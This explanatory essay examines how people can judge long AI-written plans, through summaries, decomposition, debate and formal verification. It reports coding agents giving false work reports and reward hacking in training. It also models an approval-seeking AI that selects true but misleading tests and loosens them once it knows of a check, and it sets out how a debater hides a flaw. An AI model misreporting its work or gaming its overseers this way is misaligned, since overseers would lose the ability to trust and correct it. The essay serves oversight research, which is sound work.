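Some reports are false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. One agent reported that it had fixed a program's database setup, but its new code discarded every instruction meant for the database. The collection includes only cases that someone caught, so it can't show how common false reports are.

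### The foam slide

People lose important details in summaries too. In January 2003, during the launch of the space shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Boeing engineers estimated the damage while the crew was in orbit and presented the results to NASA on slides.

One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which suggested that the estimate erred on the side of caution. Its last line gave the volume of the foam that hit the shuttle as an estimated 1,920 cubic inches and that of the test foam as 3 cubic inches, a ratio of 640 to 1. Later analysis put the ratio at 400 to 1.

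The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes. The manager who heard it passed on a short spoken version that left out the uncertainties, and the team in charge of the mission discussed it for three minutes. The engineers also wanted photographs of the wing, but they had left out the slide that said so. The managers concluded that the foam was no threat to the flight. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

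The summary merged "we have tested this and it's safe" with "we haven't tested anything like this", two statements that should lead to different decisions. In *Columbia Accident Investigation Board* (2003), Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, blamed PowerPoint, calling it "inherently defective" for serious technical work. Several readers of his website replied that muddled writing would have been just as dangerous in an ordinary document. One of them, the advertising writer David Glover, rewrote the slide's message as three bullet points: the tests used small pieces, the real piece was much larger, and nobody knew how much damage it could do. His version has 27 words and takes about seven seconds to read.

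Glover's version supports his side of the argument because it is also a bulleted slide, yet it keeps the detail that mattered. It might not have saved the crew, though. Managers had already turned down a request for photographs, and many at NASA had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem. In addition, the slide was about the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, while the fatal damage was to a different material on the front edge of the wing.

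### The nuclear war plan

Sometimes a summary describes what the principal asked for, but the plan itself differs. During the Cold War, American presidents issued written guidance on how to fight a nuclear war. A military staff in Nebraska turned that guidance into the Single Integrated Operational Plan, which matched weapons to targets.

From the 1960s on, presidents tried to get more choice about how much a nuclear strike would destroy. Jimmy Carter's and Ronald Reagan's guidance included limited strikes and options that would spare cities. Planners wrote the strike plans without reference to that guidance, according to Burr's *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020). Civilian officials at the Pentagon gained some control over the planning only in the mid-1980s, and didn't review the plan thoroughly until the Cold War ended.

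Hardly anyone outside the military could have noticed, because very few people in the White House or Congress had ever read the plan, and even fewer understood how guidance became targets, according to the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001). The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes a 1982 briefing where Reagan heard about the plan, with an aide, Thomas Reed, as "stage manager".

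The remedy was to read the plan at its most detailed level. In 1991, General George Lee Butler, who commanded U.S. nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, compared each target and weapon with the president's directives. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* quotes him calling this "my sanity check of why a target needs to be struck". A separate review by Pentagon civilians that spring also led to changes, and the military removed its targets in Eastern Europe.

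Much of the record is still secret, so outsiders can't tell how far the planners deliberately ignored the guidance. Burr puts much of the blame on distance and the lack of any civilian check. An AI's summary could go wrong in the same way if the AI wrote it from the principal's request instead of from the plan's steps, because the summary would then match the principal's wishes regardless of what the plan did.

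### A summariser with an interest in approval

An AI may also have a stake in the answer, for example because its developer trained it on users' approvals. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) work out how far someone with such a stake can steer a rational listener without lying. In their example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to carry out and must then report the full result to a judge, who knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction.

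The same calculation applies to plans. Suppose an AI proposes 100 plans, of which 30 are good. A good plan gains the principal $10,000 and a bad one loses $10,000, so the principal approves any plan that is at least 50% likely to be good. With no further information, the principal would refuse them all. If the principal knew which 30 were good, they would approve those and gain $300,000.

The AI can get twice as many approvals by choosing a test that every good plan passes and three-sevenths of the bad ones also pass. Coming in under budget might be such a test. The AI reports the result truthfully and reveals nothing else. Sixty plans pass, 30 good and 30 bad, so the chance that a passing plan is good is

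0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

That is just enough for approval. The principal approves 60% of the plans, and half of those are bad. Every statement in the AI's summaries is true, and the principal knows how the AI chose its test. But the losses from the bad plans cancel the gains from the good ones, so the principal is no better off than if they had refused every plan.

A stricter principal is harder to persuade. In this model, the largest share of plans the AI can get approved is the share that are good divided by the confidence the principal requires. If a bad plan does nine times as much harm as a good plan does good, the principal must be 90% confident that a plan is good before approving it. With 30 good plans, the AI can then get about 33 approved, three of them bad. Robertson similarly finds that persuasion works less well on a judge who is especially reluctant to convict an innocent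 person.

Most real agents propose mostly good plans, which makes their summaries less informative. Suppose 99% of plans are good, a good plan gains $10,000 and a bad one loses $100,000. The principal needs to be about 91% confident that a plan is good to approve it, and is already 99% confident, so approves without reading the summary. An AI that aims only for approval gains nothing by making the summary more informative, and could lose some approvals.

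Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the AI commits to a test before it knows the result. An AI that picks the most flattering true facts after seeing each plan could win a trusting principal's approval even more often, since almost any plan does well on something. A principal who knew what the AI could have reported would treat omissions as a bad sign.

An independent check helps less if the AI knows about it. Suppose the principal can catch half of the bad plans without rejecting any good ones. If the AI doesn't know this, the check removes 15 of the 30 bad plans that would have gone through, and the principal gains $150,000. If the AI does know, it can choose a looser test that 60 of the 70 bad plans pass. The check then removes 30 of them, and the principal still approves 30 good plans and 30 bad ones. A check that the AI knows about helps only if it catches more than four-sevenths of the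 bad plans, because fewer than 30 would then get past it even if all 70 passed the AI's test.

Keeping the check secret may not work for long. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) shows how a persuader who watches a listener's decisions change over many rounds can work out what the listener learns from other sources. However, the AI in this model loses nothing when the principal catches a bad plan. It would have a reason to be more selective if, for example, each catch made the principal refuse its next ten plans.

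### Opening the source

A principal can ask for a summary in which every line links to its source. Readers in Wu and colleagues' study took about two and a half minutes to read one of the 450-word passages at the bottom of a layered summary. At that pace, checking every line of a 20-line summary takes 50 minutes, and a principal with ten minutes can check four lines. If one line is false, the principal has a 20% chance of checking it.

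A principal learns more from these checks about the AI than about any one plan. If ten summaries each contain one false line, a principal who opens two random lines in each summary has a 65% chance of finding at least one false line. Finding one may be reason enough to stop relying on the summaries.

The link has to lead to something other than the AI's own account, such as the supplier's contract or the output of a test. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly want people to check agents' finished work against the observed result instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. Using another AI to check saves time, but it may accept unsupported claims. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 99 claims from agents' reports by hand, they found 63 unsupported, and their AI judge had accepted 37 of those. They drew no conclusions from that judge's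 verdicts.

Source links also can't reveal an omission, because an omitted item has no line in the summary to carry a link. The director could check every line of a payroll summary and still not learn about the pension top-up.

### Asking questions

Questions can bring out facts that the summary left out. When Xu and colleagues put their questions directly to the agents that had done the work, the agents scored 94%, compared with 52% for a reader of the agents' reports, because the reports omitted information the agents had.

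A separate AI with access to the full record scored 93%, so the principal can question a system that has no stake in the answer instead of the agent seeking approval. The second AI still relies on the agent's record, but that record includes commands and test results as well as the agent's own commentary.

A short question and a 100-word answer take about a minute, so a director could ask roughly ten questions in ten minutes. The difficulty is knowing what to ask. In the experiment, a model that already had the facts wrote the questions. A director who has never heard of the pension top-up wouldn't know to ask about it, though "Does anyone lose money under this plan?" would probably uncover it.

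### Fixed headings

The principal can ask that question about every plan by requiring the same headings each time: which steps are irreversible, what the plan costs, and who is harmed. The AI then no longer chooses which subjects to cover. An ordinary summary could leave out the top-up without saying anything false, but if the AI writes "nobody" under "who is harmed", it has made a false statement that the director can hold against it later.

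Xu and colleagues tested something similar by adding different kinds of summary to the agents' reports. The reports alone conveyed 2% of the facts that a reader couldn't have inferred.

| Addition to the reports | Extra reading time | Score on those facts |
|---|---|---|
| Summary in the agent's own format | 1 minute | 3% |
| Summary with a fixed structure | 2 minutes | 28% |
| Summary aimed at what reports usually omit | 4 minutes | 60% |

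Part of the improvement came from the summaries being longer. When Xu and colleagues limited the aimed summaries to about one minute's reading, the score fell to 11%. They also gave a model the full record and had it rewrite whole reports without making them longer. Aiming these rewrites at the usual gaps did no better than asking for a good report. The evidence is therefore fairly good for spending an extra one to three minutes on a structured summary, but weaker that the headings themselves cause the improvement.

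The heading for irreversible steps should usually be short. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, about one action in 310 looked like an irreversible command, such as deleting a whole folder, or about one every five sessions. Software can detect many of these commands by their wording, so the principal needn't rely on the AI to list them. Harm to people is harder to detect automatically, because the AI has to notice that eleven workers are losing money and recognise that the director would count it as harm.

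A principal with ten minutes could spend two on the fixed headings, two on a 500-word summary, five on opening the sources for two lines, and one on a question. The headings should come first because an answer under one of them can show which lines to open and what to ask. In the payroll plan, the answer "eleven part-time workers lose a pension top-up" would be enough to make the director stop and read the contract.

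## Can a plan be split into parts small enough to judge?

A principal who can't read a whole plan can share the work. *Decomposition* means splitting a judgment into smaller ones, each made with only part of the whole in view. At 250 words a minute, forty reviewers with ten minutes each could read all 100,000 words of a long plan between them. Combining their opinions into a sound opinion of the whole plan may be harder than finding the reviewers, and a part that looks fine alone may do harm when combined with another part.

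### Rooms and cubicles

Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) explains when the parts of a system can be studied separately. It calls a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts affect each other only weakly. Its example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and poorly insulated partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, after a few hours those in the same room will be about equally warm, but the rooms will still differ. After several days, the whole building will be nearly the same temperature. An observer can therefore study one room over a few hours and ignore the rest. Over several days the other rooms matter, but only through their overall temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough.

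A plan with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts. Checking every pair for conflicts at a minute each takes 82.5 hours. If the plan divides into ten groups of ten, reviewers can check the 450 pairs inside the groups and then make 45 comparisons between whole groups, which takes 8.25 hours. But each comparison of two groups replaces 100 checks of individual pairs, so the shortcut is safe only if the groups affect each other through something simple, such as their total cost.

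Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature and society, although they are very rare among all conceivable systems. He made a partial exception for the economy, where consumption has strong links to most industries. A charity's bank balance and staff time probably link the parts of most of its plans in the same way. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls his account of social systems incomplete because he never incorporated later ideas about complex adaptive systems.

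Simon also noticed that an outline can show how its main parts relate and the details inside each one, but tends to lose the links between details in different parts. In the payroll plan, the old supplier's notice period would come under "contracts" and the pension top-up under "staff benefits". Two reviewers who each read only one of these sections could both approve what they read without learning that the plan pays for the shorter notice period by dropping the top-up.

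When a plan divides cleanly, a reviewer also loses less work to interruptions. Simon imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One has to start the watch again whenever the phone rings. The other builds stable units of ten parts, joins those into larger units, and loses only the unit he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of a call while either is adding a part, Simon estimated that the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000. A principal who has to hold a whole plan in mind while other requests keep arriving has the same problem as the first watchmaker.

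### Safe steps, unsafe plan

Suppose a charity has $300,000 in the bank and needs at least $100,000 to be sure of paying its staff. An AI proposes three steps, and a different person reviews each:

- Put $90,000 in a savings account that allows no withdrawals for 90 days.
- Pay $70,000 now for a year of software, to get a discount.
- Accept a grant that pays for an $80,000 project, but only after the charity has spent the money.

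| Steps carried out | Cash left |
|---|---|
| Any one | $210,000 to $230,000 |
| Any two | $130,000 to $150,000 |
| All three | $60,000 |

Each reviewer correctly finds that their step leaves enough cash. Checking every pair of steps wouldn't reveal the problem either. But one person can easily catch it by adding up the cash, without reading anything else, because the steps affect each other only through the bank balance.

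Other conflicts can't be found by adding up a total. Suppose one reviewer lets the charity publish an anonymous staff survey, with answers grouped by team and length of service, and another approves a web page that lists everyone's team and start date. Anybody who reads both can work out who accused the finance manager of falsifying expenses. To prevent this, somebody has to think of comparing the two documents.

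The AI that writes a plan usually decides how to divide it, so it can separate, even by accident, two steps that a reviewer ought to see together. A principal can reduce this risk by asking a second AI to list what the parts share, such as money, people, data and deadlines, and then regrouping the plan so that the most closely linked steps are together.

### Consulting copies of yourself

Christiano proposed taking decomposition much further. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), he imagines a person who can question a machine that answers exactly as that person would. The imitated person has the same machine and can consult further copies, and so on. He calls this *HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

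For example, the charity's director asks whether to approve the payroll plan. With ten minutes to answer, the director splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether anybody loses money and whether the charity can go back to the old supplier. A copy of the director takes each question, spends ten minutes on it, and passes harder pieces to further copies, until the questions are small enough to answer directly. Each copy then combines the answers it receives and passes the result back up.

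Christiano called HCH the best precise model he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", but also a pretty problematic one. One reader objected that the definition may fit many different machines, some of them strange. For instance, if every copy passes the question on unchanged, any answer is consistent with the definition. Limiting the number of levels removes that difficulty, because the copies at the bottom have to answer the question themselves.

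Nobody can copy a director, but developers can train a model to imitate one. *Iterated amplification* builds up to something like HCH in stages, which Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021):

1. Train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks.
2. Give the person a harder question and let them pass pieces of it to the model.
3. Train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together.
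4. Repeat, with the newest model as the helper.

If the person asks ten sub-questions each time, the first model imitates one judgment, the second 11, the third 111, and the fourth 1,111. The person never works on anything for longer than ten minutes. But the fourth model produces its answer without writing out the 1,110 smaller judgments beneath it, so a principal who doubts the answer can't inspect them. Each model also copies the mistakes of the one before it and may add its own.

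### 1,111 judgments

A written-out tree with ten branches at each point and three levels below the top requires 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 judgments, or about 185 hours of work at ten minutes each. The principal makes only the top judgment, and if everyone on a level works at once, the answers can reach the principal in half an hour.

Someone still has to do the other 185 hours of work. If people do it at $100 an hour, the review costs about $18,500. If 1% of plans are bad and the review catches 90% of them, then by the earlier rule for when reading pays, the review is worth that much only if a bad plan would cost over $2 million. One person could read the 100,000-word plan in 6 hours and 40 minutes. The tree takes 28 times as long because its reviewers spend most of their time thinking about small pieces and explaining them to each other.

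AI reviewers could do the work for far less money, but their errors accumulate as answers move up. If each reviewer on the bottom level wrongly objects to 1% of sound parts, a good plan draws about ten objections. Real warnings can also get lost on the way up, as details do in a summary of summaries. If each level passes on 90% of them, only 66% survive all four levels, and each may arrive among ten false ones.

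If three reviewers judged each bottom-level part and the majority decided, false objections would fall from ten to about 0.3, but the total would rise to 3,111 judgments, or about 519 hours. The 0.3 figure depends on reviewers making their mistakes independently. Three copies of one AI model will probably make many of the same mistakes, so a second and third copy would add much less than two more people.

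### Passing up the hard cases

Companies rarely send every decision up through every level. The economist Luis Garicano explained why in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, learning to solve problems and asking someone else are both costly, so the cheapest arrangement is for front-line workers to learn the common problems and pass up only those they can't solve. Each higher level has fewer people, who specialise in rarer problems.

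Suppose AI reviewers judge 1,000 parts of a plan, settling 950 and passing 50 up to a second level. The second level settles 40 of those, and a third settles eight of the remaining ten. The principal gets the last two cases and can spend ten minutes on each. The total work hardly changes, at 1,062 judgments, but the principal now spends their time on the two hardest choices in the plan instead of on a digest of ten answers.

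In Garicano's model, workers know when they can't solve a problem, but a reviewer of AI plans may settle a case that only looks easy. For example, replacing one standard benefits package with another seems routine, so a reviewer who doesn't compare the two line by line will miss the pension top-up and never refer it to the director. An organisation can partly guard against this by also sending upward a random sample of the cases reviewers considered easy, and counting how many they got wrong.

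### How much should each reviewer see?

A reviewer who sees only a small piece of a plan can finish quickly, and others can repeat the review with little effort. A short passage also gives a manipulative AI less room to build a persuasive story. But when the pieces are smaller, more of the steps that depend on each other end up in different pieces. The table shows a plan of 100 parts divided among reviewers, with each part going to only one person.

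| Parts each reviewer sees | Reviewers | Share of pairs that somebody sees together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1% |
| 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 2 | 49% |
| 100 | 1 | 100% |

Overlapping assignments can cover every pair of parts, but with ten parts per reviewer this takes more than 110 reviews instead of ten. That many reviews is feasible when AI does them. Some groups of three parts would still never be reviewed together, and finding the charity's cash problem required seeing three parts together.

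Ought (2018), a non-profit that studied how to divide up thinking, at first gave each reviewer about 90 seconds per piece of a question. People worked frantically, which may have made the problems harder than they needed to be. Ought then tried limiting how much text each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters (about 67 words), and came to prefer this.

### Ought's trials

Those first trials took place online, in seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each. In most of them, participants split up reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. A question that would take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought believed the participants could have solved many more with extra time, and drew no firm conclusion about whether the approach works.

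In another trial, 98 programmers signed up to solve mathematical puzzles in relay. Each worked for ten minutes and then left notes for the next. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles over about 47 hours and solved four of the puzzles. Many were new to the format, so a practised team might do better.

Ought then ran experiments, described in its *What we do and why* (2019), in which one expert was honest and another tried to trick a judge into accepting a wrong answer. The judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read no more than 650 characters, far less than the whole review. Both experts had read all of it. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each pair of answers went to another judge who faced the same problem. The experts could not lie about quotations from the review.

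Ought couldn't show that judges reliably picked the honest expert. The trees of questions also grew too large. One tree reached 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and still had no answer after two months. So that the game could finish, Ought had the two experts agree to explore only one path down the tree and accept each other's answers elsewhere.

A third round tested arguments one step at a time. Ought (2020) had staff read Roger Ebert film reviews and write claims about them that were almost certainly true or almost certainly false. They supported each claim with quotations, or with sub-claims that had their own quotations, and a second expert added opposing quotations. Each judge saw only one step of an argument. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

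| What the judges worked from | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Sub-claims with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures are optimistic because Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' opinions after seeing the data. Two other rules it tried on the arguments with sub-claims gave 55% and 59%. The results don't clearly show that adding sub-claims helped.

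Even at its best, this method would be a poor fit for most approvals. Suppose it judges 1,000 plans, of which 990 would gain $10,000 each and ten would lose $100,000 each. It stops nearly all the bad plans but also refuses about 580 good ones, so the principal gains about $4.1 million. Approving every plan unread would gain $8.9 million. The method would do better than that only if each bad plan lost more than about $600,000.

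Some of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which seemed to fit. Other parts of the review showed that they were older (one was a college graduate, for example), but no short quotation made this clear. The AI book summary that turned a request for a dance into a marriage proposal made the same kind of mistake. Ought examined nine false claims that had got through under one of its rules and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight.

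### Splitting questions for language models

Ought later had language models do the pieces. In *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a developer starts with a simple way of splitting a task, finds the piece where the model goes wrong, and splits or rewrites that piece. To find the placebo used in a medical trial, for instance, a model might list the experiments in the paper and then check each one for a placebo. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on that task, from 53% to 70% on judging whether patients had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on answering questions about computer science papers.

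The models were weak by current standards, so the exact gains are out of date. The developers also used known correct answers to find the faulty pieces, and a principal with a new plan has no such answers. Reppert and colleagues cite an earlier finding that language models that had answered every sub-question correctly still got the overall question wrong about 40% of the time. That rate will have changed since, but a review still has to test how the parts are combined, separately from the parts themselves.

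More recent experiments mostly use *debate*, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Debate needs far less human labour than a full tree, because the debaters choose which branch to follow. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. A critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to a single library, then to which version of it the company has installed. A person can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

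Judges seem to benefit from hearing an opposing argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites several experiments in which judges who heard a debate were more accurate than judges who heard only one AI, which was assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested whether debate helps a weaker judge tell right answers from wrong ones in subjects with checkable answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training models through debate made them less likely to earn good marks from an AI judge without doing the task well. It leaves for future work the "fuzzy" tasks that no program can mark, which include most of the plans a charity director would see.

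### A flaw that nobody can find

Debate relies on the honest debater being able to point to the mistake in the other side's argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could tell where. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

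Their logical example shows how to build one. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks some other claim, A, that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these is false. It's the second if A is true and the first if A is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater then defends each assertion the same way, which produces four assertions, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and still only one is false. A judge who picks assertions at random has to check about 920 of them for a 90% chance of finding the false one. At ten minutes each, that takes over 150 hours.

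An honest argument can be just as long, and a single mistake can ruin it too. The two cases look much the same to the judge, because one debater says the argument is probably sound, the other says it contains a mistake somewhere, and every step the judge checks looks right. In some of the honest physics arguments, a judge would have needed to be at least 99% confident about individual steps to reach the right verdict. Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden flaws, so it isn't clear how often a fresh opponent would do better.

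People's reasons for a correct belief may also be hard to write down. An experienced payroll manager who has seen many similar plans fail may be right that a new one will go wrong, without being able to name the faulty step. An AI can have the same difficulty. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's short computation may become an impossibly long argument once every step has to be simple enough for a person to judge.

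Iterated amplification has a version of the problem. A model may split a question into sub-questions it can't answer, guess the answers, and produce a tree that looks good. In a comment on the post, Barnes said that it isn't always possible to tell such a tree from a good one without unpacking the whole tree. She and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument if it is short enough to check or if it would take many mistakes to overturn it. They doubted that many important decisions have arguments of either kind.

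### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

The best replies since then focus on arguments that only many mistakes could overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues change who has to find the error. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a part where the probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden one falsehood among ten parts and neither AI can tell which part is false, the estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover cannot show that any of those figures is badly wrong, so hiding the flaw gains it very little.

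This fairness also lets the estimator defeat a true argument by doubting many of its parts a little. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in how likely its parts are to be true. If each part has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small ρ. The method rejects correct arguments that fail this test. The guarantee against a dishonest prover also holds only on average over many questions, and the limit on the estimator's effort includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* parts, which is 64 for two parts and over a billion for ten.

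The first version of the proof had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the researchers later found and fixed. Experts can therefore miss a flaw in a long argument, even when they are studying how such flaws get missed.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method with a stronger guarantee, which holds for each question separately. The critic may either challenge one part or show that the whole argument is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case the proposer loses. Suppose an AI claims that most of 99 papers support its view. If it says that 66 do but most don't, it must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who picks one at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of exposing a false claim, and after ten picks the chance is about 94%. But if the AI says that only 50 of the 99 papers support its view, an error about a single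 paper can overturn the majority, and the critic would have to check all 50.

At three levels of splitting, the first kind of argument gives the critic about a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a falsehood on each run. About 190 runs, each ending in one human judgment, raise the chance of reaching one to 95%. Checking everything would take nearly a million judgments. Li and colleagues proved that no method can do much better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. In its analysis of a related kind of debate, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) also limits how sensitive a computation may be.

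Many plans are as sensitive as an argument can be. For example, the claim "Nobody loses money under this plan" is true only if it's true of every worker and every contract. With ten parts at each of three levels, Li and colleagues' measure gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, which is no better than checking every part at the bottom. Decomposition therefore helps least with the plans that most need review, because one bad step in them ruins the whole plan.

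A principal can sometimes change the plan so that it tolerates mistakes. Suppose an AI proposes renewing 100 supplier contracts, any of which may contain a hidden $1,000 charge. If the charity can't afford even one such charge, a single bad contract makes the plan fail, and a reviewer who reads 20 contracts at random has only a 20% chance of finding it. If the charity sets aside $20,000 first, the plan fails only when more than 20 contracts are bad, and reading 20 at random would then find at least one of them over 99% of the time. In the payroll plan, the charity could promise to make up any pay or benefits that staff lose in the switch. The part-time workers would then get their pension money even if every reviewer missed the top-up, as long as one of the eleven noticed that it had stopped.

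## Which plans can be approved without reading all of them?

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes most people a while, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works without knowing how somebody found it. If a plan is easy to check in this way, a principal can approve it because it passes the check, and its length hardly matters.

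The check needs a *specification*, a written statement of the requirements the result must meet. The principal still has to read the specification and judge whether it describes what they want, because a result can pass the check even when the specification is wrong. Checking therefore saves attention only if the specification is much shorter than the plan.

### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had developed it with Anthropic's Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. At the 200 lines an hour recommended for code review, one person would need 85,000 hours to read it, or more than 40 working years. The fastest independent checking program accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds (Sutherland,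 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

People did have to read the statement that Alpöge's proof establishes. It takes up two lines in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and means that wherever the zeta function equals zero, apart from the known cases −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is ½. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude could not pick an easier one.

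The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified four things:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The 17 million lines compile without errors.
- The theorem they prove is exactly that statement and not a similar one.
- The proof is valid.

Experts in Lean and number theory had to judge the statement, but computers could do nearly all the rest. People also needed to know what the proof assumed, because a proof that assumed the Riemann hypothesis would also compile. Sutherland's log shows that this proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

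Proof checkers can have bugs, and Lean has had one of the kind that can let a false proof through. The communities therefore used several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of them come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

Most people can't read Lean, so they have to take the experts' word for all this. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls believing a Lean-checked result "basically an appeal to authority". That's fair, but it's a much better authority than the AI whose work is up for approval. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which might not look independent enough, but he published the files and commands so that anyone could repeat them, and dozens of people compiled the proof themselves.

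A valid proof may also leave people without an explanation. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that five days after the proof's release, there was still no complete account of it that mathematicians could follow. This doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true, but a similar gap could matter for a plan, because a principal who knows only that a plan meets its conditions won't know which steps to change if a supplier goes bankrupt halfway through.

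### When the statement is long

Few specifications are as short or as well understood as the Riemann hypothesis, and even short ones can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because they couldn't prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

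Other statements are too long for a quick look. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which would take 28 hours to review at 200 lines an hour. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

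A check can also cover less than readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 results that came with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code was a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the paper could easily have thought the computer had confirmed the main result.

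### Proving that software won't crash

Companies can use the same method on software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

The proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into those libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program exits without crashing or misusing memory for any input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

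However, the guarantee applies only to a mathematical model of one kind of processor running Linux, and only to the parts of a library that the test programs reach. It also covers only crashes, so a payroll library could have a flawless proof of this kind and still pay everyone the wrong amount. To rule that out, someone would have to write down the correct pay for every kind of worker, including rare cases such as part-time workers with a pension top-up.

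### Porting Bun in 11 days

Tests require less than a proof, because they only compare a program's behaviour with the expected result in particular cases. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the engineer Jarred Sumner describes how he relied mainly on tests when he had Claude rewrite Bun, which runs JavaScript programs and is downloaded 22 million times a month. The project moved about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year. Up to 64 copies of Claude did it in 11 days, for around $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he and his employer both had an interest in the project looking good.

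At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines in a minute, and a person would need six and a half hours to review them at the recommended pace. The finished change added more than a million lines. If Sumner had read nonstop at the recommended pace for all 11 days, he would have covered about 5% of them.

Sumner focused instead on the translation process. He talked to Claude for about three hours about how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and read through the resulting guide. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Other copies of Claude then looked for faults in every change, while he checked whether they were catching real discrepancies. He also compared a lot of the old and new code side by side. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of repairing each line.

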